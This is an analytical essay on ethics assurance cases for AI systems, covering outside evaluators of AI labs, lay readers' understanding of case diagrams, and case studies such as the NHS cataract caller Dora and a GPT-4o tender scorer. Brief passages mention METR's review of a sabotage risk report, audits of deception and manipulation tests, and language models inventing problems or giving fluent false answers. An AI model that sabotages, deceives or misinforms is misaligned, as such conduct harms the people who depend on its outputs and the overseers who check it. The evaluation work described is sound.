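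Even when an outside reviewer has generous access, the public can't check the evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed this and listed what it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore see the main conclusions without much of the supporting evidence, and have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

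In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the commentator SE Gyges argues that METR's checks on Anthropic deserve little trust. METR discloses that its staff have social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit.

The ties are a weakness, but METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, which has some value. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) is an example of how a developer's argument can be reviewed. METR read the unredacted report, judged its evidence generally clear, and said where more analysis would help.

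Payment creates a similar problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

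Being paid by the company under review doesn't necessarily compromise a reviewer. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation gets most of its income from the nuclear companies it regulates, but those companies can't refuse to pay or switch to a more lenient regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose their evaluators and can replace them.

These evaluators all focus mainly on safety, but some of their work could also support an ethics case. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and manipulation, both of which bear on PRAISE's principle of autonomy. However, none of the evaluators represents the workers, patients or passengers whom the models will affect. An ethics case would also need members of these groups inside the company, or at least a way for them to put questions to the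 evaluators.

### Language models as reviewers

A residents' group that can't afford an expert might use a language model to look for flaws in an ethics case. In a similar test, Yu and colleagues turned established criteria for reviewing assurance cases into formal rules, then used them in prompts for four models to review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also reported some that didn't exist and made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

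The models tested are now well behind the best available, so current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study also scored reviews only for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, so it does not show how many serious flaws the models missed. A reviewer could score well on all three and still overlook a serious flaw such as the hot pipe in the Nimrod.

Models are already useful for the tedious parts of a review, such as finding claims with no evidence or a definition that changes halfway through a 500-page document. Using them for this would leave people more time to look for defeaters. A model can also suggest objections. Given a description of design B, it could quickly draft complaints on behalf of pedestrians, cyclists and blind people, and might identify a group the company had forgotten.

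But if the company uses the same model to revise its case until no objections remain, the lack of objections is no longer good evidence that the case is sound. A sound case and an unsound one could both pass, so the likelihood ratio would fall towards 1. The company might also be tempted to consult simulated residents instead of real ones, but a model that predicts what a pedestrian might say about the taxis can't accept the risk on the pedestrian's behalf.

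### When more evidence won't end the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to keep looking for defeaters until they are confident that no credible new information would overturn the case. Engineers can get reasonably close to this for an insulin pump. In an ethics case, some defeaters would remain no matter how much information the authors gathered. For example, no study of the taxis would persuade a utilitarian who counts only deaths that it matters who bears the risk.

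It helps to sort objections by what could answer them. If cyclists say the taxis can't see them at dusk, engineers can run a test. If a disability group says nobody consulted it, the company can consult it and reopen the case. If pedestrians accept all the figures for design B but call the distribution unfair, someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

Britain separates these kinds of disagreement when it assesses new nuclear reactors. A company that wants approval for a design publishes its safety documents online, invites comments from anyone and replies to them, and the regulators can see both the comments and the replies. People can use this process to ask whether the company has calculated a risk properly. The documents are highly technical, so the process attracts useful criticism only if people have the knowledge and patience to read them. Specialist regulators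 found the problem with the EPR's control systems.

Arguments about whether Britain should have nuclear power belong outside the comment process. Before companies can use a new type of reactor, the government has to decide whether the reactor's benefits outweigh the harm its radiation may do to health. In 2010 the energy secretary, Chris Huhne, decided that they did for the EPR and one other design. He turned down requests for a public inquiry, and Parliament approved his decision on the two designs. The decision probably didn't persuade opponents of nuclear power, but they knew who had made it and could vote against the government at the next election.

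Scrutiny transfers to ethics cases with a similar change. Outsiders can look for factual errors and missing objections much as they do in a safety case, as long as they have access and the company has to reply. Someone the company didn't choose must rule on the disagreements that remain. For design B, the council could publish the pedestrians' objection in their own words, its reasons for overruling them, and the date it will reconsider. The pedestrians may still think the council is wrong, and they can campaign against the councillors or, if the council broke the law in reaching its decision, take it to court.

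## Can people without specialist knowledge understand an ethics case?

Pedestrians who want to challenge a council's decision about robo-taxis have to understand the company's ethics case. Porter and colleagues describe assurance cases as accessible to people without specialist knowledge, but later in the same paper they warn that "visibility alone does not guarantee understanding". They add that readers may have very different backgrounds, and leave the problem for future work.

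Both statements can be true if they concern different readers. Porter and colleagues make the first statement while arguing that assurance cases help people from several disciplines work together. A lawyer on such a team may know nothing about sensors but has years of practice following long arguments, while a pedestrian may have no training in either.

The statements may also concern different tasks, since someone can understand every symbol in a diagram without being able to tell whether the evidence is good.

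### One claim about pedestrians

PRAISE requires a company to argue that it has managed each hazard for each group at risk. Porter and colleagues give the example of a taxi that endangers some pedestrians because its training data included too few people like them. If the company claims to have managed this hazard for wheelchair users, anyone assessing the claim has four things to do.

| Task | Question for the reader |
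|---|---|
| Read the notation | What do the boxes, arrows and symbols mean? |
| Follow the reasoning | If the supporting claims are true, has the company managed the hazard? |
| Judge the technical evidence | Do the tests show that the taxis reliably detect wheelchair users? |
| Judge the value choice | Is the remaining risk to wheelchair users acceptable? |

Most people could guess that the boxes at the bottom of a GSN diagram support the ones above. They are less likely to guess that a solid circle in PRAISE's diagrams means the authors must repeat a claim for every hazard and group, or that a small folder means the argument continues in another diagram. A reader who misses the circle may think one statement about pedestrians covers all pedestrians. A page of explanation would prevent most such mistakes, though even the published definitions of GSN's context symbol allow more than one interpretation.

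Following the reasoning takes patience more than training. Porter and colleagues argue that the company will keep a hazard under control because somebody will monitor it. A pedestrian can point out that the company might count missed wheelchair users for years without doing anything about the problem. The argument needs a further claim, perhaps that the company will withdraw the taxis from any street where they miss too many people.

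The technical evidence is harder to judge. Suppose that the company's taxis failed to detect walking adults in time in 4 of 2,000 trials, and wheelchair users in none of 100. By the rule of three, 100 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent, which is 15 times the 0.2 per cent measured for walking adults. A statistician would notice this, but a layperson might conclude that the taxis are better at detecting wheelchair users. An engineer might also ask whether the test wheelchairs reflect radar the way the ones people use do.

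Wheelchair users may know more than either of them about what to test. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a research centre on inclusive design in Toronto, gave an example in *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter is Not Better* (2018). Treviranus had tested machine learning models meant to guide vehicles through intersections on the case of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models drove on and hit her. The developers said they would train the models on more data about people in wheelchairs, but afterwards the models ran her over with greater confidence. This is one anecdote about simulations, and today's models may well do better. But anybody who knew the friend could have suggested the test, whereas a statistician checking the developers' figures might have found nothing wrong.

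Suppose further trials show that the taxis fail to detect wheelchair users twice as often as other pedestrians. The company could close the gap by driving more slowly after dark, but passengers would wait longer. An engineer can estimate the extra waiting time, but that estimate doesn't settle whether wheelchair users should bear the extra risk. Wheelchair users know best what that risk would mean for them. Some might stop going out at night, which would improve the accident figures but leave them worse off. They may know less about how the delay would affect a nurse travelling home from a late shift, so the decision shouldn't depend on their view alone.

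### What comprehension studies have found

No published study seems to have tested whether laypeople can understand an ethics case. The closest evidence comes from studies of other diagrams, and most of the participants had a background in computing.

Engineers adopted diagrams partly because prose had caused problems. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) explains that safety arguments in ordinary text can be ambiguous and badly structured, so people on a project may understand them differently. It describes better comprehension as the main benefit companies get from GSN, but only among people who work on the project.

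Tables can be easier to understand than diagrams. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi tested how well 61 professionals, with an average of nine years' experience, understood security risk assessments presented as tables, diagrams with text labels or diagrams built from icons. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports that participants gave the most complete and accurate answers with tables, and that text labels worked better than icons.

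Adding diagrams to text may work better than replacing the text. Staron, Burden and Heldal report an experiment in Italy and a repeat in Sweden, with 87 students in all. The students understood a system's requirements better when the document included diagrams, and they took no longer. A taxi company could therefore publish its case as a diagram with a table and a plain description. However, neither experiment used GSN, and looking up a risk or a requirement is easier than deciding whether an argument works. Tables are good for finding facts, but a diagram may be better at showing which claims would lose support if one test turned out to be faulty.

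Asking people which format seems clearest is a poor way to choose one. *Improving the Understandability of Conceptual Models via Abstract Notation Engineering* (2026) compared two notations for rules about the order of steps in a process. The 14 participants preferred the redesigned notation and rated it clearer, but they made about as many errors with it as with the old one. If a company asks residents whether its ethics case is clear, some of those who say yes will have misunderstood it.

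Much of the research on assurance-case notations relies on such ratings, or on how well people build a case. Selviandro, Sutopo and Wulandari (2023), in *Dialectical Assurance Case using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel Notation*, tested symbols for counter-arguments on 26 people from informatics who already knew the notation. The average ratings for usefulness and ease of use were both about 1.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Selviandro (2021), in *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*, compared the same notation with GSN by measuring how accurately and quickly people built cases, and reported that experienced users found it more intuitive than an existing notation. Building a case takes a different skill from reading one that somebody else built, which is what a pedestrian has to do.

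Beginners can pick up symbols fairly quickly. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024) tested 25 computing students and academics on diagrams of how attackers might break into a system and how defenders could respond. Although 80 per cent of them had never studied these diagrams, the participants could generally understand parts of one. They had more difficulty applying the notation. After a short lesson on GSN's symbols, pedestrians would probably also understand the boxes but might still miss a gap in the argument.

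Not all professionals like the diagrams either. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had experience with structured notations such as GSN. Many said the notations helped them and their colleagues organise information, but four were critical. One complained that "all kinds of stuff added that's unnecessary" distracted from the argument.

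Tower blocks in England would be a good place to study lay readers of safety cases. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, whoever is responsible for a residential building at least 18 metres or seven storeys high must write a safety case report, and residents have a right to ask for further information about the building's safety. Many people with no engineering background therefore have a strong personal reason to read this kind of material, but there doesn't seem to be any published research on how much of it they understand.

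### A simpler notation and its price

Some developers of ethics cases have tried to make the diagrams easier to read. Burr and Leslie chose simplicity over completeness so that more people could take part. The Alan Turing Institute's *Components of an Assurance Case* describes the result, TEA, as less expressive than other methods "but (hopefully) easier to understand". Nobody seems to have published a test of whether it is easier.

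TEA has five elements: a goal claim, property claims that make it more specific, evidence, and optional strategies and context. The draft *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform Standard* (2024) tells authors to write clearly and concisely and to avoid more than three levels of property claims.

TEA's simpler notation leaves some distinctions out of the diagram. Suppose the taxi company assumes that the wheelchairs in its trials look the same to the taxis' sensors as the ones people use. In GSN, the author can mark this as an assumption, so readers know that nothing in the case supports it. The institute's guide to TEA has no symbol for an assumption. The author could present it as context, but then it would look the same as a description of the city. The draft standard allows context to be attached only to the top-level goal, so the assumption would also be far from the trials that depend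 on it.

Like basic GSN, TEA has no separate element for the warrant. Kaas and colleagues want authors to explain the warrant in lay language whenever it requires specialist knowledge. An author can do this with a property claim, such as "100 trials are enough to reveal a serious problem with detecting wheelchair users". Writing that sentence might have made the company notice that it wasn't true. But the diagram will look complete even if the author forgets to add the claim.

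Safety engineers have made similar compromises. The Ministry of Defence says that claim trees, another way to draw an assurance case, can be seen as a simplified version of GSN. NASA researchers have tried dropping the diagram. Heavner and Holloway (2017) proposed two formats for people who find diagrams difficult, one like a short book and the other a table. Another NASA proposal, *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, also uses text, but stays closer to traditional ideas about argument and has room for counter-arguments. Other computer scientists want to make the arguments more formal, but *Formal Assurance Arguments* warns that this could limit the audience to people who can read formal logic.

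If the public should be able to read an ethics case, losing some precision is probably worth it, as long as specialists can get a fuller version. But a pedestrian couldn't tell from even a perfectly clear diagram whether 100 trials are enough, or whether wheelchair users should have to accept a higher risk. People writing a case will need help too. The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* says that developing a case can be complex even if its structure is simple, and offers a training curriculum.

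### Is ethical judgement a specialism?

Perhaps pedestrians should leave questions about fairness to ethicists, as they leave questions about radar to engineers. The philosopher Peter Singer defended a version of this idea in *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that deciding what is right often requires gathering facts, drawing distinctions and checking arguments for mistakes, so someone who has practised these skills and has time to use them should usually reach better conclusions than someone who hasn't. Singer was replying to philosophers such as C. D. Broad, who had written that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the general public lacks.

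Later experiments gave Singer's critics some support. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked professional philosophers and other people to judge imaginary moral dilemmas, and varied the order in which the dilemmas appeared. The order shouldn't matter, but it influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. But a quick survey doesn't give philosophers the time and information that Singer thought important. An ethicist who spent three months on the robo-taxis might do much better.

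Moral expertise is hard to check. Sarah McGrath argued in 2011 that people can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but have no independent way to find out how often a supposed moral expert is right. A council choosing between two ethicists who disagree about what is fair to wheelchair users could compare their degrees and publications, but not how often each has been right about fairness.

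Even if people could find a reliable moral expert, they would also have a reason not to defer to that expert. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that people need to understand why something is right, and that taking somebody's word for it doesn't give them this understanding. If wheelchair users ask the council why they should face twice the risk, "our ethicist said it was fair" is a poor answer because it doesn't explain why the risk is fair. An engineer's word that the radar works is more useful to them, because they mainly want to know whether it works.

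Ethicists are still useful. One might notice that the company compares how wheelchair users fare with how other pedestrians fare when that favours the taxis, and with how wheelchair users fare in today's traffic when it doesn't. Once an ethicist has pointed this out, everyone else can see it too. The ethicist in PRAISE's discussions needs this kind of skill with arguments, but no special authority over the answer.

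Laypeople's moral judgements can be wrong too. Residents may care too little about a group they dislike, or may not have thought about people outside the city. But they are much better placed to question an ethicist's judgement about fairness than an engineer's judgement about radar, because an ethicist's reasons don't usually depend on measurements the residents cannot make.

### Summaries, filters and people who can explain

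A company can make technical evidence easier to judge by interpreting some of it for readers. In the public version of the ethics case, it could write, "In 100 trials, the taxis detected every wheelchair user. This is too few trials to be sure they always will, and they could still miss as many as 3 in every 100." A reader doesn't need to know the rule of three to understand this or to ask for more trials.

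Readers' understanding also depends on how a summary presents numbers. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems such as working out how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive test. The students reasoned correctly about 16 per cent of the time when the problems used percentages and 46 per cent when they used counts of people. Even with counts, more than half of the answers were wrong, so a company shouldn't expect readers to combine several figures themselves.

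A plain version can also be accurate but misleading. If the company shortened its summary to "The taxis detected every wheelchair user in our tests", the statement would be true, but readers would be more confident than they should be. Somebody independent needs to check that the plain version and the full one would lead readers to the same conclusion.

Burr and Leslie suggest that software could filter a case to show each group only the parts relevant to it, or restate technical claims more simply. A wheelchair user could go straight to the detection trials without reading about air quality. Filtering has a particular disadvantage in ethics, because fairness depends on comparisons between groups. A wheelchair user who saw only the claims about wheelchair users wouldn't learn that other pedestrians face half the risk. The filter would have to keep these comparisons even when the reader hadn't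 asked for them.

Readers can also rely on other people. A representative from a disability charity could spend weeks on a case that most wheelchair users would never open. The charity's members have to decide whether to trust the representative, and the representative may have to decide which engineer to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how laypeople can choose between experts whose work they can't check, by asking whether other experts agree, whether the expert has something to gain, and how often the expert has been right before. Wheelchair users can find out who paid for the trials far more easily than they can assess the radar.

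With enough time and help, laypeople can weigh technical trade-offs. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, reports on two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members of the public. Over five days, the jurors heard from experts and considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or give better explanations. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, they generally preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important. The jurors drew these sensible distinctions without engineering expertise. But they were choosing between imaginary systems described by neutral organisers, which is easier than finding the weak point in a company's own argument.

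Experience with safety cases doesn't show whether the public can understand an ethics case, because safety cases have never depended on ordinary readers in the same way. An airline passenger doesn't need to understand the aircraft's safety case if a competent regulator does. Lawyers, ethicists and others who work with arguments every day may well find the format as readable as engineers do. For pedestrians, an ethics case needs a plain version that has been tested on readers like them, which safety cases mostly lack.

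Such a test needn't be expensive. The company could give its summary to 100 residents and ask them how many trials involved wheelchair users, what the company still doesn't know, who decided the remaining risk was acceptable, and what they would say to change that person's mind. If 60 of them think the taxis never miss a wheelchair user, the company should rewrite the summary before asking anyone to agree to it.

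## What happened when ethics cases were built for real systems

Nobody seems to have tested an ethics case on ordinary readers in this way, partly because so few ethics cases exist. The fullest attempt to build one is for Dora, an automated assistant that phones NHS patients after cataract surgery. The University of York team behind PRAISE had named three early signs that their method works: people can build a case with it, using it raises issues that other methods would miss, and the discussion leads to specific changes that make a system fairer.

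### Four workshops on Dora

Dora calls patients on a landline or mobile phone. Its software transcribes what the patient says, classifies it, chooses the next part of the conversation and reads it aloud. Staff at Ufonia, which makes Dora, check the results and send them to the hospital, which arranges further care for anyone who may have a problem. Twelve NHS trusts had already commissioned Dora when Kaas and colleagues wrote about it, so the ethics case could improve the service but came too late to inform the decision to launch it.

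Kaas and colleagues, half of them from Ufonia, ran the four workshops as semi-structured discussions, each covering different modules of PRAISE. They thank Nick de Pennington, who also works for Ufonia, for early help. Before discussing justice, they wrote out the assumptions behind their earlier claims, such as that consistent calls lead to healthier patients, and looked for evidence.

Kaas and colleagues still wanted to include patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers, Dora's technical team and regulators. Aisling Higham, one of the Ufonia authors, lists a post at an Oxford hospital in a later paper, so the group probably had some clinical experience. But nobody spoke for patients or for the clinicians who work with Dora's results, so PRAISE's final negotiation was closer to a practice run. Kaas and colleagues called their findings interim when they presented them in Edinburgh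 in July 2023.

### The evidence about patients

The group had good evidence of Dora's accuracy. Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, compared Dora with eye specialists on 225 patients at two hospitals. Dora flagged 94 per cent of the patients who needed further care (its sensitivity) and cleared 86 per cent of those who didn't (its specificity). Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 patients need further care:

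| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need further care | 282 | 18 | 300 |
| Don't need it | 98 | 602 | 700 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Clinicians would have 380 patients to deal with instead of 1,000, but Dora would miss 18 who needed a clinician. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity is 85 to 98 per cent, so the true number could be from 6 to 45.

A nurse on the telephone would miss some of these patients too. Kaas and colleagues list a comparison with human callers as future work, and without one it is hard to say whether Dora increases or reduces risk.

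Later evidence is reassuring. In *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, Higham, Sideri and colleagues (2026) studied 1,636 patients at two hospital trusts. Of those Dora cleared, only 0.3 per cent needed an unplanned change of treatment or an extra appointment within two weeks. This is much lower than the table might suggest, perhaps because specialists often want to see patients who turn out to need nothing new. Hospital records could also miss people who sought help elsewhere.

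Dora saves hospitals work. Kaas and colleagues cite a review of 1,015 calls, in which 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of them (60 per cent) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. That is 44 per cent of everyone Dora called. Most patients also seemed to like it. In one survey, 56 per cent gave it 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it.

### What the group noticed about clinicians

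The NHS has two safety standards for health software, and Ufonia had analysed how Dora might fail. This work dealt with dangers to patients, such as a missed complication or a call to the wrong person. Kaas and colleagues concluded that risks to clinicians had received less attention.

Dora takes over routine calls, which might free clinicians for more interesting work, or might leave them with only the difficult cases and exhaust them sooner. Trainees would also get less practice at talking to patients who are recovering normally. The outcome depends largely on how the hospital uses the time it saves.

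Individual clinicians have little say in whether to use Dora, because the hospital decides. They can intervene before Ufonia receives the list of patients, but much less once the calls begin. Kaas and colleagues noticed that it is hard to give clinicians more control during the calls without losing much of the benefit. Dora can call all 80 patients on a clinic's list at once, and no clinician could listen in on that many conversations.

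The clinician may still take the blame if something goes wrong. Kaas and colleagues use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a machine they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If Dora clears a patient whose retina is tearing, a doctor who discharges the patient based on Dora's report might be liable. A doctor who overrules a correct recommendation might be liable too. Kaas and colleagues found the law unclear in both cases.

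The group also worried that patients who don't speak English, have complicated needs or are uncomfortable on the telephone might get worse care than those who can use Dora, or feel that they do. In one cataract service, though, the average wait for follow-up fell from six weeks towards a target of three or four after it began using Dora. Patients who can't use Dora may therefore see a clinician sooner, if the hospital spends the time it saves on them.

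Kaas and colleagues say that PRAISE revealed issues that people might otherwise have overlooked. They are right that the safety work had concentrated on patients, but PRAISE may not be the only reason these issues came up. Two of the York authors, Habli and Porter, had written about accountability for medical AI in 2020 and co-authored a 2023 paper warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks". They might well have raised the subject in any meeting about Dora. The language problem was also already known, because patients must be able to hold a conversation in English to be eligible for a call. PRAISE probably helped by making the group consider these problems together and ask whether the overall arrangement was fair.

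### When is a limit on autonomy "undue"?

Kaas and colleagues found no clear breach of PRAISE's rule against undue constraints on autonomy, which in Dora's case protects patients and frontline clinicians. But they did so only by assuming that the constraints they had identified were not undue. They left open whether that assumption was true, so they did not show that nobody could reasonably object to Dora.

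Their reason for leaning towards it was that NHS patients can often opt out of a form of care but are not always asked to opt in, and that clinicians already follow many procedures somebody else chose. By that standard, Dora is not unusual. But a constraint can be normal and still excessive, and a health service that gives its staff too little say could use the same argument to justify giving them no more.

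A comparison with other procedures would be more useful if it included what clinicians get in return for following them. Doctors have little choice about following a national protocol, but they can usually point to it if the treatment goes wrong. They may have no such protection when they follow Dora's recommendation. One could therefore call the constraint undue until the hospital has said who answers for Dora's mistakes. This test wouldn't settle every case, but managers could act on it.

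The claim that patients consent is also weaker than it looks. Kaas and colleagues treat consent as implicit in accepting the call and staying on the line, but that makes sense only if patients can realistically refuse. At the two trusts that Higham and colleagues studied, Dora called again if a patient didn't answer. If it never got through, staff checked the patient's notes and usually discharged them. The trusts saw this as similar to missing a clinic appointment. But someone who ignores the call because they don't want to talk to a machine may lose their follow-up. Of the 1,580 eligible patients, 222 never answered, for whatever reason.

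The group suggested letting patients choose a call from a human instead, which would largely solve this problem. It would also cost money, though perhaps not much if most patients were happy with Dora.

### Did Dora change?

The group also proposed a telephone number for patients with concerns, clear rules about who is responsible for what, opportunities for clinicians to develop their skills, and reinvestment of some of the gains in staff and infrastructure. These proposals are specific enough to act on, which counts in PRAISE's favour. But there seems to be no published evidence that a hospital or Ufonia made any of these changes because of the ethics case. Kaas and colleagues also planned wider workshops and had approval to record participants' views, but the results do not appear to have been published.

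The best candidate for a change is a version of Dora that speaks other languages. The University of York's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations* (2025) announced a trial of Dora in ten languages with 800 cataract patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Every patient will still have the usual in-person appointment after Dora's call, so a mistake by Dora shouldn't cause anyone to miss their follow-up. Higham and Ernest Lim, who co-wrote the ethics study, are leading the trial.

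Their involvement makes it plausible that the workshops had some influence. But the announcement doesn't mention the ethics case and describes York's contribution as a safety framework. Ufonia also had an obvious reason to expand, since language barriers affect more than a million people in the UK.

Patients did help with this version. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour discussion with seven Turkish-speaking adults in May 2025. The participants gave their first impressions of a recorded call in Turkish before learning that the caller was an AI. One said of automated calls in English, "I just put the phone down," but the group accepted the idea of such calls in Turkish for routine follow-up, provided that the hospital told them about the call beforehand and that Dora spoke more slowly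 and proved the call wasn't a fraud, for instance by giving their hospital number.

In two hours, the patients raised both a new risk and an advantage that Kaas and colleagues don't list. Several relied on their adult children to interpret, and many wanted to discuss their health without relatives or interpreters present. For them, an automated call could increase autonomy, whereas the earlier workshops had mostly considered how Dora might reduce it. Seven people recruited by a charity can't represent all Turkish speakers, and Sevgi and colleagues say more isolated patients may have other priorities.

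The new version will also use a large language model for the conversation instead of fixed rules, though fixed rules will still decide whether to flag the patient. Kaas and colleagues concluded in 2023 that Dora does not deceive or misinform people. That conclusion needs new evidence, because a language model can give a fluent but false answer that nobody wrote in advance.

Higham and colleagues did examine fairness in the English version, and found that the results of calls didn't differ significantly by age, gender or ethnicity. In their summary they go further, writing that Dora worked equally well for patients of all ethnic backgrounds. But only 37 patients were black, and a percentage from so small a group can easily be 16 points too high or too low. The data also come from 2022 and early 2023, before Kaas and colleagues published their suggestions, so they can't show whether the suggestions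 helped.

Other work on Dora has focused on whether it is useful and easy to use. The University of Surrey describes a workshop in which 16 members of a hospital's patient and public group tried it for bone-health calls. In the Netherlands, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* reports that a Dutch version cleared 41 per cent of patients, compared with 63 per cent of those who completed their calls in Higham and colleagues' study. The Dutch calls came one week after surgery instead of three, which may explain the difference. An ethics case that relies on the time Dora saves in Oxford would still need new figures for a Dutch hospital.

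### Mental health, airspace and government tenders

Three other projects have applied related methods to AI, with different aims.

| System | Top-level claim | How far the work has got |
|---|---|---|
| Digital mental health tools | The tool is fair, or its workings are explainable | Templates for others to complete |
| Computer model of UK airspace | The model is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses | Partly complete |
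| AI reviewer of government tenders | The new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one | A full argument, tested on invented tenders |

The mental health project used TEA. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes how the institute held events with stakeholders in 2022 and developed two argument patterns with them. The fairness pattern covers bias, exclusion, discrimination and whether the benefits are equitable. The explainability pattern includes whether people can make their own informed decisions. Involving stakeholders this early is an advantage over the Dora study. But the patterns apply to anything from a wellness app to a headband that records brain activity, and a template can't show whether a particular app is fair. The institute also warns that a full case takes time and expertise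 that a project team may not have.

The airspace project also uses TEA, but its claims are technical. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* concerns a model in which researchers train and test AI air traffic controllers. The project team can check much of the argument by comparing the model's predicted aircraft paths with real radar records. The paper deliberately sets aside the official guidance on ethics, safety, security and explainability, and does not yet claim that the model meets its goal. It adds elements for assumptions and justifications to TEA's basic set. The project is good evidence that TEA can organise a complicated engineering argument. It provides hardly any evidence about ethical arguments, although somebody still has to judge how much error is acceptable, given that trainee controllers might one day use the model.

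The tender case comes closest to an ethical conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a government process in which two people score each supplier's bid. A pilot system replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team gave the model the scoring rules but didn't train it on past decisions, because that training would have made its scores match the human reviewers' scores for the wrong reason.

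A tender has no correct score, so Lee and colleagues compared the new process with the old one. Across 200 invented tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0 per cent of the time, and human-AI pairs 2.8 per cent. Lee and colleagues had set a limit of 5 per cent, and concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

The difference of 0.2 percentage points equals less than half a tender in 200. If each tender counts once, as either consistent or inconsistent, the true rate for the AI pairs could also be about 6 per cent, which is over the limit. Lee and colleagues report 95 per cent confidence that the rate is under the limit. That confidence would be easier to justify if they had counted several scores for each tender.

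Consistency is also a poor measure of fairness. Two reviewers who both favour large, well-known companies will agree with each other and treat small companies badly. Lee and colleagues say they measured fairness too, but the figures in their argument are for inconsistency. The two reviewers worked independently in the test, whereas the pilot system is supposed to help the human by supplying assessments and reasons. If the human starts to defer to those assessments, agreement will rise even if the decisions get worse.

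Lee and colleagues did not argue that the old process was an acceptable standard, because the government had already approved it and the procurement rules. Safety engineers borrow standards from regulators in the same way, and doing so made the case much easier to finish. But the government had approved a process with two human reviewers. A supplier who loses a contract might accept that the new process is just as consistent and still object that one of the reviewers can't be questioned about its decision the way a human can.

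### No comparison group

None of these projects compared a team that built an ethics case with a similar team that didn't, so it is impossible to say how many of the problems with Dora would have come up anyway. The York team hopes that, in the long term, people will adopt systems with ethics cases more widely than systems without them, but this is just as hard to assess. Dora had conducted more than 60,000 NHS appointments by July 2025, but hospitals had started using it before the ethics case existed, and it saves them money.

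A small experiment could answer part of the question. Researchers could give the same description of Dora to 20 groups, each with two patients, two nurses, a manager and an engineer. Ten groups would work through PRAISE, and the other ten would spend the same time discussing what might be wrong with the service. Reviewers who didn't know which groups had used PRAISE could then count the serious problems each group found and judge how practical its remedies were.

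If both sets of groups did equally well, it would suggest that including patients and nurses matters more than using the template. Adding ten groups of researchers and company staff, like the one that studied Dora, would test this directly. The study's researchers could return after a year to see which remedies the hospitals had adopted and ask the clinicians whether they now knew who would be blamed for a missed retinal tear.
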